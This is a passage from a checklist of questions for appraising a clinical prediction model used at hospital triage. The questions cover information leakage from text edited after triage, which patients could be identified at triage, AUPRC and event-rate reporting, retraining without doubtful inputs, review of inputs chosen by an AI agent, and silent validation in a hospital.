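4. If the model reads text, who wrote it, and could anyone have edited it after triage?
5. Could a nurse tell at triage which patients the study would have included?
6. Does the paper report the AUPRC and the event rate as well as the AUROC?
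7. What happens to the score when the researchers remove the doubtful inputs and retrain the model?
8. If an AI agent chose the inputs, did its instructions state the prediction time, and did anyone check its code?
9. Has a hospital run the model silently and compared its score with the finished records of the same patients?
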